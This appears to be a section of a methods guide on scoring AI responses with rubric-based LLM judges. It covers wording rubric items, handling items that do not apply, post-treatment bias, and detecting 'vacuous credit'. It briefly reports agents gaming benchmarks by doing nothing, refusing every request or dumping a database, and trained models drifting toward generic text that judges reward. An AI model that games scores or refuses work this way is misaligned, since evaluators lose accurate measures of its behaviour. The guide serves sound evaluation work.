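The clearest rule is to put one requirement in each item, since partly met items made up over a third of the errors in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. Under their judge prompt, if an item uses "such as" or "including", a response can pass by mentioning just one of the examples. A response that mentions only a rash would therefore pass the item "Lists warning signs, such as a stiff neck, confusion and a rash". If all three signs matter, they should be three items, with the original weight divided among them.

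An item should also state what counts as meeting it. Item 3 of the running example ("lists the warning signs that call for a doctor") leaves the judge to decide which signs those are, so the developer should name them for each prompt. Kim and colleagues found that reversing the scale usually mattered less for qualities that a judge could check against a source than for broad ones such as coherence. The pattern had exceptions, including safety, and they offer it as a hypothesis. Words such as "entirely" are also risky. Rao and Callison-Burch noticed that judges interpreted top grades such as "Entirely accurate" sometimes more strictly and sometimes more leniently than human raters did. They didn't test whether new wording would help.

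Affirmative wording is safer than negative wording. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared affirmative and negative wordings of the same requirements for customer-support conversations, in Korean and English. Agreement was lower with the negative wording, and the drop was much larger in Korean. In one case, the judge described the conversation correctly but applied the negative rule backwards. Comparing its verdicts on the two wordings exposed the error, which would not have been found by reading its explanation.

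Items that check for the absence of a behaviour are difficult to word. A developer can remove the negation by replacing "does not recommend antibiotics for a cold" with a penalty for "recommends antibiotics for a cold", but "met" then means that the response did something bad. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, needs several paragraphs of instructions to stop judges from treating "met" as a sign of a good response. It may be simpler to ask the judge whether the behaviour is present or absent and let the scoring program subtract the points.

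The rubric needs items that check for the absence of faults that a change is likely to cause, such as invented facts or padding when a condition encourages detail. The developer should also mark items that depend on a situation that may never arise, because they need their own scoring rule.

The wording should then stay fixed for both conditions. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that rewording a rubric or reversing the order of its criteria could shift scores even when the meaning stayed the same, especially in methods that give the judge the raw text. To check for this before the main comparison, a developer can score a small sample with two or three equivalent wordings. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of this sensitivity, warns that some verdicts would change even with the same wording, so the sample also needs a repeat run with the original wording. If new wording changes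 12% of the verdicts on an item and the repeat run changes 10%, the item's wording is probably fine, but if the repeat run changes only 1%, the item needs rewriting.

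## How to score items that do not apply

Four of the ten items in the running example begin with "if". When a response recommends no drug, the scoring program still has to do something with item 7 ("if the response recommends a drug, it names the risks"), and each way of handling it gives a different total.

Dropping an inapplicable item cannot favour one condition if the prompt alone determines whether the item applies. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025), a benchmark for AI systems that support family caregivers, works this way. It scores conversations on safety (weight 0.20), compliance with medical rules (0.15), trauma-informed design (0.15), belonging (0.34) and memory (0.16). Short conversations don't test memory, so Madad leaves it out and divides each remaining weight by their sum:

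$$\tilde w_d = \frac{w_d}{\sum_{j \in D_s} w_j}$$

Here $D_s$ is the set of qualities that scenario $s$ tests. If a scenario does not test memory, the remaining weights add up to 0.84, and dividing by that sum raises the weight of safety from 0.20 to 0.24. Every model is tested on the same scenarios, so the adjusted weights are the same for all of them.

Physicians can also decide case by case whether an item applies. In *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated online consultations, at least two physicians reviewed the reference answers for each case. These answers mark a referral as not applicable if, for example, the patient is already in hospital and doesn't need a new one. A cheaper option is the applicability check in *PReMISE*, where a language model reads the prompt and the item but no response. The model keeps the item if a response to that kind of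 prompt could succeed or fail on it.

Such a check would keep item 7 for a question about headaches, because a response might well recommend a painkiller. Some responses may not, though, and the two conditions can differ in how often their responses recommend one.

### Five policies and a reversal

Suppose all the responses within a condition get the same result on each item. Condition A has the new system prompt. Its responses meet four of the six fixed items, but don't name the likely cause or list the warning signs. They recommend no drug, dose or home remedy and cite no study, so none of the four conditional items applies.

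Condition B has no system prompt. Its responses meet five of the six fixed items and fail the one about presenting a diagnosis as certain. They also recommend a drug, give a dose, suggest a home remedy and cite a study, so all four conditional items apply. They include the drug's risks and the ages for the dose, but don't describe the evidence for the remedy or give enough detail for a reader to find the study.

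| Policy for inapplicable items | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as met | 8/10 = 0.80 | 7/10 = 0.70 | A by 0.10 |
| Leave out and rescale | 4/6 = 0.67 | 7/10 = 0.70 | B by 0.03 |
| Give half credit | 6/10 = 0.60 | 7/10 = 0.70 | B by 0.10 |
| Count as unmet | 4/10 = 0.40 | 7/10 = 0.70 | B by 0.30 |
| Remove all four conditional items before scoring | 4/6 = 0.67 | 5/6 = 0.83 | B by 0.17 |

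The judge made no mistakes here, and the responses are the same in every row. Only the policy changes the winner.

One formula covers most of the table. Let $a$ be the share of the rubric's weight that applies to a response, $q$ the share of that applicable weight that the response meets, and $c$ the credit for an inapplicable item. Then

$$S_c = a\,q + (1-a)\,c$$

The variable $c$ is 1 if inapplicable items count as met and 0 if they count as unmet. For condition A, $a$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.67, so the score is $0.40 + 0.40c$. Condition B scores 0.70 whatever $c$ is. A therefore scores higher than B only if inapplicable items get more than three-quarters of their weight.

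Leaving out inapplicable items gives a score of $q$, which is the same as setting $c$ equal to $q$. Each inapplicable item then gets the response's average on the other items. This assumes that A's responses would have done as well on drugs and doses as they did on everything else.

In Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit, the judge can return CANNOT_ASSESS instead of "met" or "unmet", and the user picks one of four strategies for handling that verdict: SKIP, ZERO, PARTIAL or FAIL. Their own benchmark runs used SKIP, which leaves the item out. SKIP can give odd results when few items remain. A response with no items left scores 0, but a response scores 1 if the only item left is a penalty and the response avoids it.

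Other systems have no separate verdict for items that do not apply. The judge prompt in *CoCA* (2026), a method for training models on rubric scores, offers only PRESENT and NOT_PRESENT. In one of its examples, a response about apples passes "Does not mention strawberries" because strawberries never come up. That is right for an absence item, but a judge with only two verdicts also has to pass or fail a conditional item whose condition never arose. The researcher can't tell afterwards which passes came from items that applied.

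*ELEVATE-GenAI* (Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues, 2025) explicitly counts inapplicable items as met. It is a checklist for people who report health-economics studies that use language models, not a rubric for a judge. Each of its ten domains earns 3 points for clear reporting, 2 for ambiguous reporting and 1 for none, and "Not Applicable" also earns 3. A study that reports everything ambiguously therefore scores 20 if all ten domains apply to it, but 25 if only five do. Fleurence and colleagues make the score optional and warn against using it to rank studies, which is sensible given this rule.

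### Why leaving items out is not neutral

Rescaling also changes the weight of the fixed items, so the same omission lowers the score more in the condition where fewer items apply. In the example, failing to list the warning signs lowers a response's score by one-sixth in condition A, but would lower it by only one-tenth in condition B. The simple breakdown of a score difference into item pass rates also no longer works, because it requires every response to be scored on the same rubric.

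Rescaling can also reward responses for leaving content out. B's responses met 83% of the fixed items but only half of the conditional ones. If they had not mentioned drugs, doses, remedies or studies, their score would have risen from 0.70 to 0.83. When a response is less likely to meet a conditional item than its other items, leaving out the content that triggers that item raises its score on average.

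A less obvious problem appears when a researcher looks at one item across many prompts. Suppose the developer tests 100 prompts and, without the system prompt, the model recommends a drug on 80 of them. Forty of these 80 concern simple complaints with a familiar remedy, and the model names the risks in 36 (90%). The other 40 involve complications such as a second medicine, and the model names the risks in 20 (50%). The pass rate on item 7 is 56 out of 80, or 70%.

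With the system prompt, the model recommends a drug on just 20 prompts, all of them simple, and names the risks in 18, so the pass rate rises to 90%. If the model without the system prompt also named the risks on 18 of those same 20 prompts, the pass rate rose only because the difficult cases dropped out of the average. If the model had instead kept recommending drugs only in complicated cases, the pass rate could have fallen to 50%, and the same system prompt would have seemed to make the model worse at naming risks.

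Social scientists and medical statisticians know this as conditioning on a post-treatment variable, which means selecting cases by something that the treatment itself can change. Here the system prompt is the treatment, and whether the response recommends a drug is the post-treatment variable. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, derive the resulting error for a simple model. In the notation of the drug example,

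$$\text{observed difference} = \tau + \gamma\,(\bar u_1 - \bar u_0)$$

Here $\tau$ is the true effect on naming risks, and $\gamma$ is how much better the model does on simple prompts. Among the prompts where the item applied, $\bar u_1$ is the share that were simple with the system prompt, and $\bar u_0$ is the share without it. With $\tau = 0$, $\gamma = 0.40$, $\bar u_1 = 1$ and $\bar u_0 = 0.5$, the observed difference is 0.20, which is the false improvement from 70% to 90%, and testing more prompts doesn't reduce it.

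The error can reverse a result. Montgomery and colleagues asked 1,182 people whether they would keep a Colorado judge in office. Some had read that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Reading this lowered support by 0.214 points on a four-point scale. But when the analysis included only people who placed the judge within one point of themselves on a seven-point political scale, it appeared to raise support by 0.257 points.

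The news had made the judge seem more conservative. People who felt close to the judge after reading it were therefore more conservative themselves (4.63 on the scale) than those who felt close without reading it (3.65). The two groups answered the same question but were made up of different kinds of people. This mistake is common. Of 75 political science experiments published in leading journals from 2012 to 2014, 35 used some form of post-treatment conditioning.

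Leaving items out can also hide part of the system prompt's effect, even where the prompts happen to be comparable. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) describes a researcher who wants to know whether a community policing programme reduces crime, and is tempted to look only at places that carried it out. One objection is that this selection leaves out part of the programme's effect. Similarly, if the system prompt stops the model from recommending drugs without warnings, that may be its most important effect, but a pass rate calculated only from responses that recommend a drug does not include it.

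An automatic filter can introduce the problem without anyone noticing. To shorten their health rubrics, Metwally and McDuff had Gemini decide which items were relevant to each case, using both the user's question and the response. Its decisions matched the majority view of three medical experts 77% of the time. Raters agreed with each other as much as they did with human filtering, and average scores followed a similar trend, so the filter served its purpose of saving time.

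A filter that reads both the prompt and the response is still not safe for comparing conditions. If one response ignores the user's cholesterol and the other discusses it, the filter may drop the cholesterol items for the first response and keep them for the second. Metwally and McDuff say they used the full list to compare complete and stripped-down prompts, which avoids this problem. A developer who needs a shorter list could run the filter on the prompt alone, or keep any item relevant to either response and score both responses on it.

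### Comparing prompts where the item applies in both conditions

The fix builds on a 2002 explanation by Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out. If the treatment affects a post-treatment variable, two groups with the same observed value of that variable contain different units. The researcher should instead group units by the values the variable would take under both treatments.

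For item 7 this gives four groups of prompts: those where the model recommends a drug in both conditions, only with the system prompt, only without it, or in neither. Switching the condition can't move a prompt from one group to another, so comparing the conditions within a group is a fair test of the system prompt's effect. The lecture slides *Principal Stratification* state this property for groups of this kind in general. Only the first group can be used to compare how well the model names risks, because in the others at least one of the two responses recommends no drug.

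In medicine the groups are hard to identify. Rubin's *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* discusses drug trials that measure quality of life, in which some patients die before the measurement. Nobody can observe whether a patient who survived on the new drug would also have survived on the old one.

Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, deals with a case that is closer to a conditional item. White, Nathan and Faller had emailed US election officials a question about voter identification, under either a Latino or a non-Latino white name. Officials answered 64.8% of the Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers also wanted to know whether the replies were equally friendly, but an email that an official never sent has no tone. Coppock compared four ways of handling this:

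| Method | Effect of a Latino name on friendliness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compare only the replies | −3.5 points | −7.5 to 0.5 |
| Count no reply as not friendly | −6.1 points | −9.5 to −2.7 |
| Use matched pairs of officials who both replied | −5.6 points | −10.4 to −0.7 |
| Work out the extreme possibilities for officials who would reply to either name | −65.8 to 64.5 points | −73 to 72.6 |

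The last method makes the weakest assumptions and is nearly useless here. Matched pairs give a more precise answer but require assuming that each official would also have replied to the other name.

A developer comparing two conditions is in a much better position, because the model can answer every prompt under both. In the drug example, the developer can identify the 20 prompts where the model recommends a drug in both conditions, and the pass rate on them is 90% in each. If the model's responses vary from run to run, the developer may put a prompt in the wrong group by looking at only one pair of responses. The developer can then sample several responses per prompt in each condition, compare the pass rates within each prompt, and average the differences. This keeps the mix of prompts the same in both conditions, but it covers only the prompts where the item applies in both, which may be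 few and unusually simple.

The plain comparison is sometimes valid. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (Piccininni and Stensrud, 2026) describes a trial of plastic surgery in which the anaesthetic kills a few patients. If those deaths are unrelated to the patients' general health and their later quality of life, the survivors in the two arms remain comparable. The condition is that the chance of survival is a product of two factors, one for the treatment and one for the patient's characteristics.

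For a conditional item, this means that the new system prompt must reduce the chance of triggering the item by the same proportion for every kind of prompt. Suppose drug recommendations had fallen from 40 to 10 for each kind of prompt, simple and complicated. At the earlier success rates, the model would name the risks in 9 of the 10 simple cases and 5 of the 10 complicated ones. That is 14 out of 20 (70%), the same as before. In the original example, recommendations fell by half on simple prompts and disappeared on complicated ones, so the example did not meet this requirement. A developer can check these proportions across kinds of prompts that are easy to label, but not across kinds that nobody thought of.

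### What it means when an item does not apply

Coppock's second method counts no reply as not friendly. This suits that study because ignoring a voter's question is itself unfriendly. The same approach would work badly for item 7, because a response that recommends no drug has no drug risks to name, and for many questions it is the better response.

The right credit therefore depends on what the developer wants from the item. If the aim is to prevent drug advice without warnings, a response that recommends no drug achieves it. The developer can turn the item into a penalty for "recommends a drug without naming the risks", which can be scored on every response. In the example, the model does this on 24 prompts without the system prompt and on 2 with it, a real reduction in harm. If users need to hear about a suitable drug, the item should become "recommends a suitable drug and names its risks",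 and a response that recommends no drug should fail. The model meets this version on at most 56 prompts without the system prompt and 18 with it. Both differences are valid effects of the system prompt, but on different outcomes, and the item's original wording doesn't show which outcome the developer cares about.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, explicitly choose when to count refusals. They measure whether training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave elsewhere. Their benchmark covers eight kinds of misbehaviour and records refusals as a separate outcome. For dangerous or abusive content, a refusal is the right response, so they keep it in the denominator and count it as good behaviour. For hallucination, deception, sycophancy and discrimination, they exclude refusals because the judge has nothing to compare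 with the reference answer.

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 prompts and misbehaves on 15 of the other 60. Its misbehaviour rate is 15% by the first rule and 25% by the second. Domingues and colleagues also publish the change in the refusal rate, so readers can see how much the excluded share may have changed. The average change ranged from −6.3 to +3.8 percentage points across their eight models.

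A model that says more also has more chances to make mistakes that no conditional item covers. Zhu and colleagues found that models which asked more questions and wrote longer replies tended to make better clinical decisions but also gave more misleading or harmful medical statements. They note that longer replies may simply contain more claims. Their scoring penalises substantive errors in recommendations beyond the reference answer, as well as the omission of necessary care. In the running example, item 5 ("makes no false medical claim") covers some of these errors. It always applies, so it would catch a wrong dose even if the developer had removed item 8.

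### Different kinds of missing verdict

A judge may have several reasons for not marking an item as pass or fail, and using one label for all of them can hide a real failure. Rao and Callison-Burch introduce CANNOT_ASSESS for responses that don't provide enough information to assess an item, which is not quite the same as the item not applying. If a response recommends ibuprofen but omits its risks, item 7 applies and the response fails it. If the judge returns CANNOT_ASSESS because it finds no information about risks, SKIP would remove that failure from the score.

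Technical failures need a different label from items that don't apply. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* for the Inspect evaluation software covers cases where the software can't extract a grade from the judge's output. The built-in judges record the sample as unscored, with the reason "grader_failed", instead of giving it a zero. The developer can then run the judge again, which wouldn't help with an item that doesn't apply.

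Unusable responses can distort a comparison more than refusals do. Domingues and colleagues exclude incoherent responses before calculating any rate of misbehaviour. After training, the share of coherent responses fell by 26.5 percentage points on average for Qwen3-8B and by 0.1 points for Qwen3.8-27B. They warn that where coherence drops a lot, the remaining responses may be a skewed sample. Item 7 has the same problem, although here the excluded responses look like noise.

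### The case for reporting two numbers

Instead of choosing a value for $c$, a developer can report how often each conditional item applied and how often the response met it when it did. For item 7 in the example with 100 prompts:

| | With system prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a drug | 20 | 80 |
| Names the risks when it does | 18 of 20 (90%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Score if inapplicable items count as met | 98% | 76% |
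| Score if they count as unmet | 18% | 56% |
| Names the risks on the 20 prompts where both recommend a drug | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Readers can calculate the next two rows from the first two, so those who prefer another policy can apply it themselves. The first two rows also show that the main effect of the system prompt is to cut drug recommendations by three-quarters. A single score of 98% would give the impression that the model almost always explains risks, when it mostly avoids recommending drugs.

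The numbers are easy to collect. The judge can answer "Does the response recommend a drug?" and, if so, "Does it name the risks?" A person can check each yes-or-no answer.

The second number still compares different prompts, so the rise from 70% to 90% may not mean that the model's warnings improved. Showing how often the item applied doesn't solve this, because the model could recommend drugs on half the prompts in each condition, but on different halves. Montgomery and colleagues cite a similar warning that, in experiments that drop inattentive participants, the people who fail an attention check under one treatment may differ from those who fail under another, even if equal numbers fail. The last row of the table addresses this problem, so it should be reported with the other two numbers.

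Small samples also make the pass rate imprecise. With 18 passes out of 20, a 95% interval for the pass rate runs from about 70% to 97%. An item that applies only five times provides almost no evidence. Reporting two numbers for each of many conditional items gives a developer many chances to pick a favourable one, and the developer still has to decide which condition to release.

These are good reasons to name one main result in advance, but not to hide the two numbers. In the running example, a reasonable main result is the score on the six fixed items, with the conditional items reported separately. Removing the conditional items would leave out important problems in B's responses, which suggested a home remedy without describing the evidence and cited a study that nobody could find.

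A developer who needs a single total should set the credit for each inapplicable item before anyone sees the scores, then recalculate the total with other values of $c$. In the ten-item example, the developer could report that B leads unless an inapplicable item earns more than 0.75 of its weight. A doctor or product manager can then judge whether not mentioning drugs deserves that much credit.

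## Credit for content that is missing, and how to detect it

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for the error in which a judge credits an item although the information or action it requires is missing from the response. In one case it reports, a patient with a new stent asks how often to go for checkups and whether the schedule depends on the region. One rubric item requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, without giving a schedule or asking anything. The item clearly applies and the response clearly fails it, but the judge passes it.

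They trace the error to two sources. The item may be loosely worded. A judge could defend passing this response if the item were "considers the patient's location", but hardly if it were "asks for the patient's location". The judge may also credit content that isn't there, even when the item is clear.

To measure how much of a score is vacuous, take the set $C$ of presence items. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the judge passes item $i$, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the response leaves out the required content completely. Then

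$$v = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i \in C} w_i\, m_i\, e_i$$

Here $P$ is the rubric's total weight, excluding penalties, so $v$ is on the same scale as the score and can be subtracted from it. In the HealthBench example about starting insulin, a response that passes the items worth 5, 7 and 6 points with no penalties scores 18/22, or 0.82. If the judge passed the 6-point item on the patient's fear of needles although the response never mentions needles, $v$ is 6/22, or 0.27. The corrected score is 0.55, and a third of the original score was vacuous.

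The false part of the difference between two conditions' scores is the average $v$ in one condition minus the average $v$ in the other. The two averages rarely cancel, because the condition that leaves out more content has more chances to earn credit for missing content. Vacuous credit therefore tends to narrow a real gap between the conditions. The formula covers only complete omissions, not items that a response meets in part or answers wrongly.

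These errors matter even more when the scores serve as a reward. Many training methods reinforce the responses that score above the average for their prompt. Suppose four responses score 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and 0.2 of the last score is credit for missing content. Without that credit, the last response would score 0.5, slightly below the new average of 0.525, so training reinforces a response it should discourage. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, the reward rose, but three stronger judges unanimously accepted a smaller share of the requirements as training went on.

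### The deletion test

Calculating $v$ requires someone to decide what is missing, and an auditing model can get that wrong too. Fan and Yoon therefore also created the omissions themselves. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit removed everything that met a chosen item and kept the generic statements around it. The other, a control, removed generic statements and kept the required content. The two training judges then scored the original and both edits. The table gives the share of passes that survived:

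| Judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% | 11.1 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% | 25.2 points |

The control is necessary because any edit can change a verdict. GPT-4o-mini withdrew 6.9% of its passes when only filler was removed, so it would probably have withdrawn some of the 18% in the main test even if the content had stayed. If all the edits worked, the gap between the two withdrawal rates is roughly the judge's Youden's J on these cases, 0.11 and 0.25, since it compares the pass rates with and without the content.

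The share of these judges' ordinary passes that are vacuous depends on how often responses omit the content, so it is not 82% or 70%. If a fifth of responses lacked the content, and GPT-4o-mini passed 82% of those and 93% of the rest, about 18% of its passes would be vacuous.

The figures also depend on whether GPT-5.5 removed the content completely, which is difficult. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to delete single facts from clinical notes. Almost a third of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place. A panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempted complete removals, and it rejected most of the others because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

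Suppose GPT-5.5 had failed just as often, leaving the content in place in 44% of cases, and the judges passed those at the control rate. The survival rate among the successful deletions would then be

$$\frac{0.820 - 0.44 \times 0.931}{0.56} = 0.73$$

for GPT-4o-mini and 0.50 for GPT-5.4-mini. That is a harsh assumption, because some of the clinical edits failed only on style, and medical chat responses are probably less repetitive than clinical notes. Even so, one judge would still pass nearly three-quarters of the responses with nothing to pass, and the other half of them.

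There are other reasons the rates may not carry over to an ordinary study. The 1,000 responses came from a model in training, which may already have learned to write the kind of generic text that these judges reward. A judge had also given these responses credit, which doesn't guarantee that they contained the required content to begin with. Finally, both judges are small models. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger judge made far fewer errors of the same general kind, so a developer using a frontier model as judge should expect lower rates, but should still measure them.

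### Why judges overlook omissions

Fox and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder for a judge to detect because a false statement gives it a sentence to check, while an omission leaves no text to examine. They tested this with 495 pairs of clinical notes, each pair consisting of a sound note and a copy with a single fault. The judge read the transcript of the consultation and one note at a time. When the fault was an added or altered statement, eight versions of the judge scored the faulty note below the sound one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the fault was an omission, the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance.

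An earlier benchmark, *AbsenceBench* (2025), found the same weakness when models had to detect deleted text. Models did substantially better when a placeholder marked each deletion. Placeholders can't be added to ordinary responses before they are judged, because nobody knows in advance where the gaps are.

Fox and colleagues tried several ways to make a judge better at detecting omissions in notes. Asking more pointedly for completeness, changing the answer format and polling the judge eight times helped little. Listing the facts in the transcript and then asking whether the note contained each one helped more. This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the sound ones. A single prompt that used the same procedure and also let the judge reason first flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Of the eight earlier versions, four gave scores, and the best of these flagged 8.3% of the notes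 with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.5%. The two yes-or-no versions that asked about completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the sound ones.

A rubric lists what to look for, which should work better than asking whether anything is missing. But the deletion test shows that a judge with a rubric can still credit a missing fact by accepting a related remark in its place. Another reason to name each warning sign in the rubric is that the judge is likely to overlook the absence of a sign that no item mentions.

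### Scoring satisfaction, coverage and support separately

Fan and Yoon's remedy is to make the judge give three scores between 0 and 1 for each item. Satisfaction is whether the response correctly fulfils the requirement. Coverage is whether the required information or action is there at all. Support is whether the response and the permitted evidence back it up. The item gets the lowest of the three:

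$$\rho_i = \min(u_i^{\text{sat}},\, u_i^{\text{cov}},\, u_i^{\text{sup}})$$

In the stent case, the judge might still give full marks for satisfaction, but coverage should be 0 because the response asks no question, so the item earns no credit. Conversely, a response that reports the wrong sample size for a study covers the requested information but doesn't satisfy the item.

Taking the minimum of the three scores makes the judge stricter on every item, including those the response meets. If the judge wrongly withholds each score 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, a response that meets an item passes only $0.95^3$, or 86%, of the time. The reduction in credit for missing content also depends on independence. A judge that wrongly passes 70% of omissions on each question would pass 34% if its errors were independent, but still 70% if it made the same mistake on all three. The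 errors are probably related, because one prompt collects all three scores.

The evidence for the remedy comes from training. Models trained without the separate checks and a similar cap on unsupported claims in the whole response scored lower than those trained with the full method, by 1.22 points on the hard part of HealthBench (where the full method scored 13.02) and by 2.59 points on a dental X-ray benchmark (where it scored 26.35). Each set-up had one training run, so chance could account for some of the difference. These results also don't measure how many vacuous passes the three scores prevent, which would require repeating the deletion test with those scores.

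Fan and Yoon also use a check that doesn't depend on how the judge interprets the rubric. A separate small model, Qwen3-1.7B, is given only the response and answers multiple-choice questions about facts the response should contain. For training, they kept only questions that the model got wrong without the response, so a correct answer suggests that the response supplied the fact. The model can still guess correctly a quarter of the time, and the method works better for checking facts than for checking actions, such as whether the response asks for a location.

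### Damaging responses and watching the total

A simpler approach is to damage a response and see whether its total score falls. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu did this on HealthBench and on WildBench, a benchmark of general requests. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences at random, or added irrelevant ones. Scores fell sharply when sentences were reversed, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench, but were much less sensitive to irrelevant additions. Lowering the score by even 25% often required changes to more than 35% of the sentences.

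*RubricRobustness* damages responses by reversing sentences, adding padding, or deleting a sentence at random, and treats a lower score after any of these as a sign that the grader is trustworthy. That is reasonable for reversed sentences. But padding removes nothing, so if a response met the items that check whether some content is present, a perfect judge would still mark them as met. If the score doesn't drop after padding and the rubric has no item against irrelevant content, the fault is in the rubric, not the judge. Random deletion is also hard to interpret, because the deleted sentence may have been filler.

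Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, show how often the rubric is at fault. They planted one medical error, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, in responses from OpenAI's o3, and compared each damaged response with its original. Clinicians who reviewed a sample judged about 80% of the errors serious enough to change a diagnosis or treatment. On HealthBench, the most common result was a tie. With each tie counted as half a win, the original beat the damaged version only 59.9% of the time. Ties were still the most common result when two other judges regraded the responses.

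Rubrics did better when they included the specific fact that the error altered. In a separate test with items written around known facts, the correct response scored higher than the false one in 79.2% of the hard pairs, again counting ties as half. Without the fact-checking items, the figure fell to 66.2%, mainly because the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. A stable total can therefore mean that the judge overlooked the damage or that no item covered it. In their version of the test, Fan and Yoon avoid this ambiguity by deleting the content that a particular item requires and tracking the verdict on that item.

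### A second judge for suspicious scores

In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for unsupported credit in results they already had. Their benchmark runs 42 models as agents that use tools and produce files. A language model helped to score 4,096 of the runs. Simple rules then flagged 182 positive scores where the run showed little sign of work, for example because the output was empty or a file was missing. A second judge from another model family reviewed these scores, found 143 unsupported and set them to zero.

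In 86 of the 143 cases, the agent repeated the same steps until it ran out of room and never finished. In 26, the judge mistook the reference answer in its own instructions for the agent's response. In one of these, the agent was asked to find anomalies in a table and wrote that there were none, but the judge praised it for identifying both anomalies. In another 20 cases, the agent wrote text that looked like a tool command, but no tool ran.

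The unsupported scores were unevenly distributed, which can bias a comparison between conditions. The 12 models that Liu and colleagues ran on their own hardware accounted for 124 of the 143 unsupported scores, and the 30 commercial models accounted for the other 19. Without the audit, the scores would have understated the commercial models' lead.

The audit also brought scores closer to those of human experts. On 100 runs, the average error fell from 0.098 to 0.049. But the audit changed only 3.5% of the judged scores, so a random sample of 100 would contain about three or four corrections, each of which could lower the average error by at most 0.01. That isn't enough to halve the error, so the sample probably contained more corrected runs than a random one would, and the improvement over all 4,096 runs was probably smaller.

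Having a second judge review only flagged cases takes little compute, but that judge can catch only errors in cases that the rules flag. The rules would not have flagged the stent response, because it was fluent, complete in form and on the right topic.

### The agent that did nothing

An empty answer can score well even when no judge makes an error. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve customers, for example by changing flight bookings. The score depends on whether the database ends up in the expected state. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the expected state is then an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing can pass.

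When the right outcome of a task is an unchanged database, an agent that does nothing passes, even though it never looked up the ticket or showed that it understood the rules. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had solved 35% of the airline tasks. If a new system prompt made that agent refuse every request, its airline score would rise to 38%, and the developer might mistake the change for an improvement.

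In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, a language model judge wrongly accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". An agent could also pass a few τ-bench tasks by printing the whole database, because the scoring program only checked whether the right words appeared somewhere in the output.

### A procedure for detecting vacuous credit

The easiest test is to work out what score an empty response should get, then have the judge score an empty response to every prompt. In the running example, a blank response meets items 5 and 6, which only require it to avoid false claims and overconfident diagnoses. The four conditional items don't apply, so the correct score is 0.20 if inapplicable items count as unmet and 0.60 if they count as met. Any excess is vacuous credit. If the judge marks "names the most likely cause" as met for a blank response, the setup has a basic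 fault, perhaps in the prompt or the software. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because a judge can score blank responses correctly and still give credit to vague text.

Next, the developer can give each prompt a response written for another prompt in the same condition, which keeps the usual length and style but removes the relevant content. If a question about chest pain gets a response about sunburn, items 1 to 3 should fail. Item 4, a next step that the user can take, may pass correctly, because "see a doctor" suits almost any complaint. If an item passes about as often with swapped responses as with real ones, it isn't separating good responses from bad, and someone should read examples to find out whether the judge or the item's wording is the cause. This test can miss a judge that wrongly passes generic statements on the right topic, because swapped responses are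 easy to recognise as off-topic.

For the deletion test, the developer should start from responses that a person has confirmed meet the item, then make two edits, one to the required content and one to the filler. The edits also need checking. When Farrow and colleagues planted errors, they used a program to confirm that nothing else had changed and a language model to confirm that the error was present. They retried each failed edit once and discarded it if it failed again. For a deletion, the reviewer also has to search the rest of the response for another mention of the same fact. The drawback of discarding difficult edits is that the test then covers only facts that a response states once.

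The deletion test doesn't detect credit for wrong or partial content. It is also of little use for items that hardly any response meets, because most responses have nothing to delete. For those items, the developer can add the missing content to some responses and check whether the pass rate rises.

In the main run, the judge should quote the words that justify each pass on a presence item. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark based on Brazilian university entrance exams, has its judge cite the relevant passage for each verdict. A program can then confirm that the quotation occurs in the response. This check would have caught the judge that mistook the reference answer for the agent's response, but not the error in the stent case, where the judge could have quoted the sentence about regional guidelines. A person or a second judge therefore needs to compare a sample of the quotations with the items.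 Absence items have nothing to quote, and some presence items depend on the response as a whole, so requiring a quotation for every pass could turn correct passes into fails.

The results should be separate for each item and each condition. A system prompt that encourages cautious, general advice may produce just the kind of text that earns vacuous credit. For item 3 of the running example, "lists the warning signs that call for a doctor", the results might look like this:

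| Pass rate on item 3 | With system prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary responses | 60% | 80% |
| Responses to another prompt | 10% | 10% |
| Generic statements removed | 95% | 95% |
| Warning signs removed | 55% | 55% |

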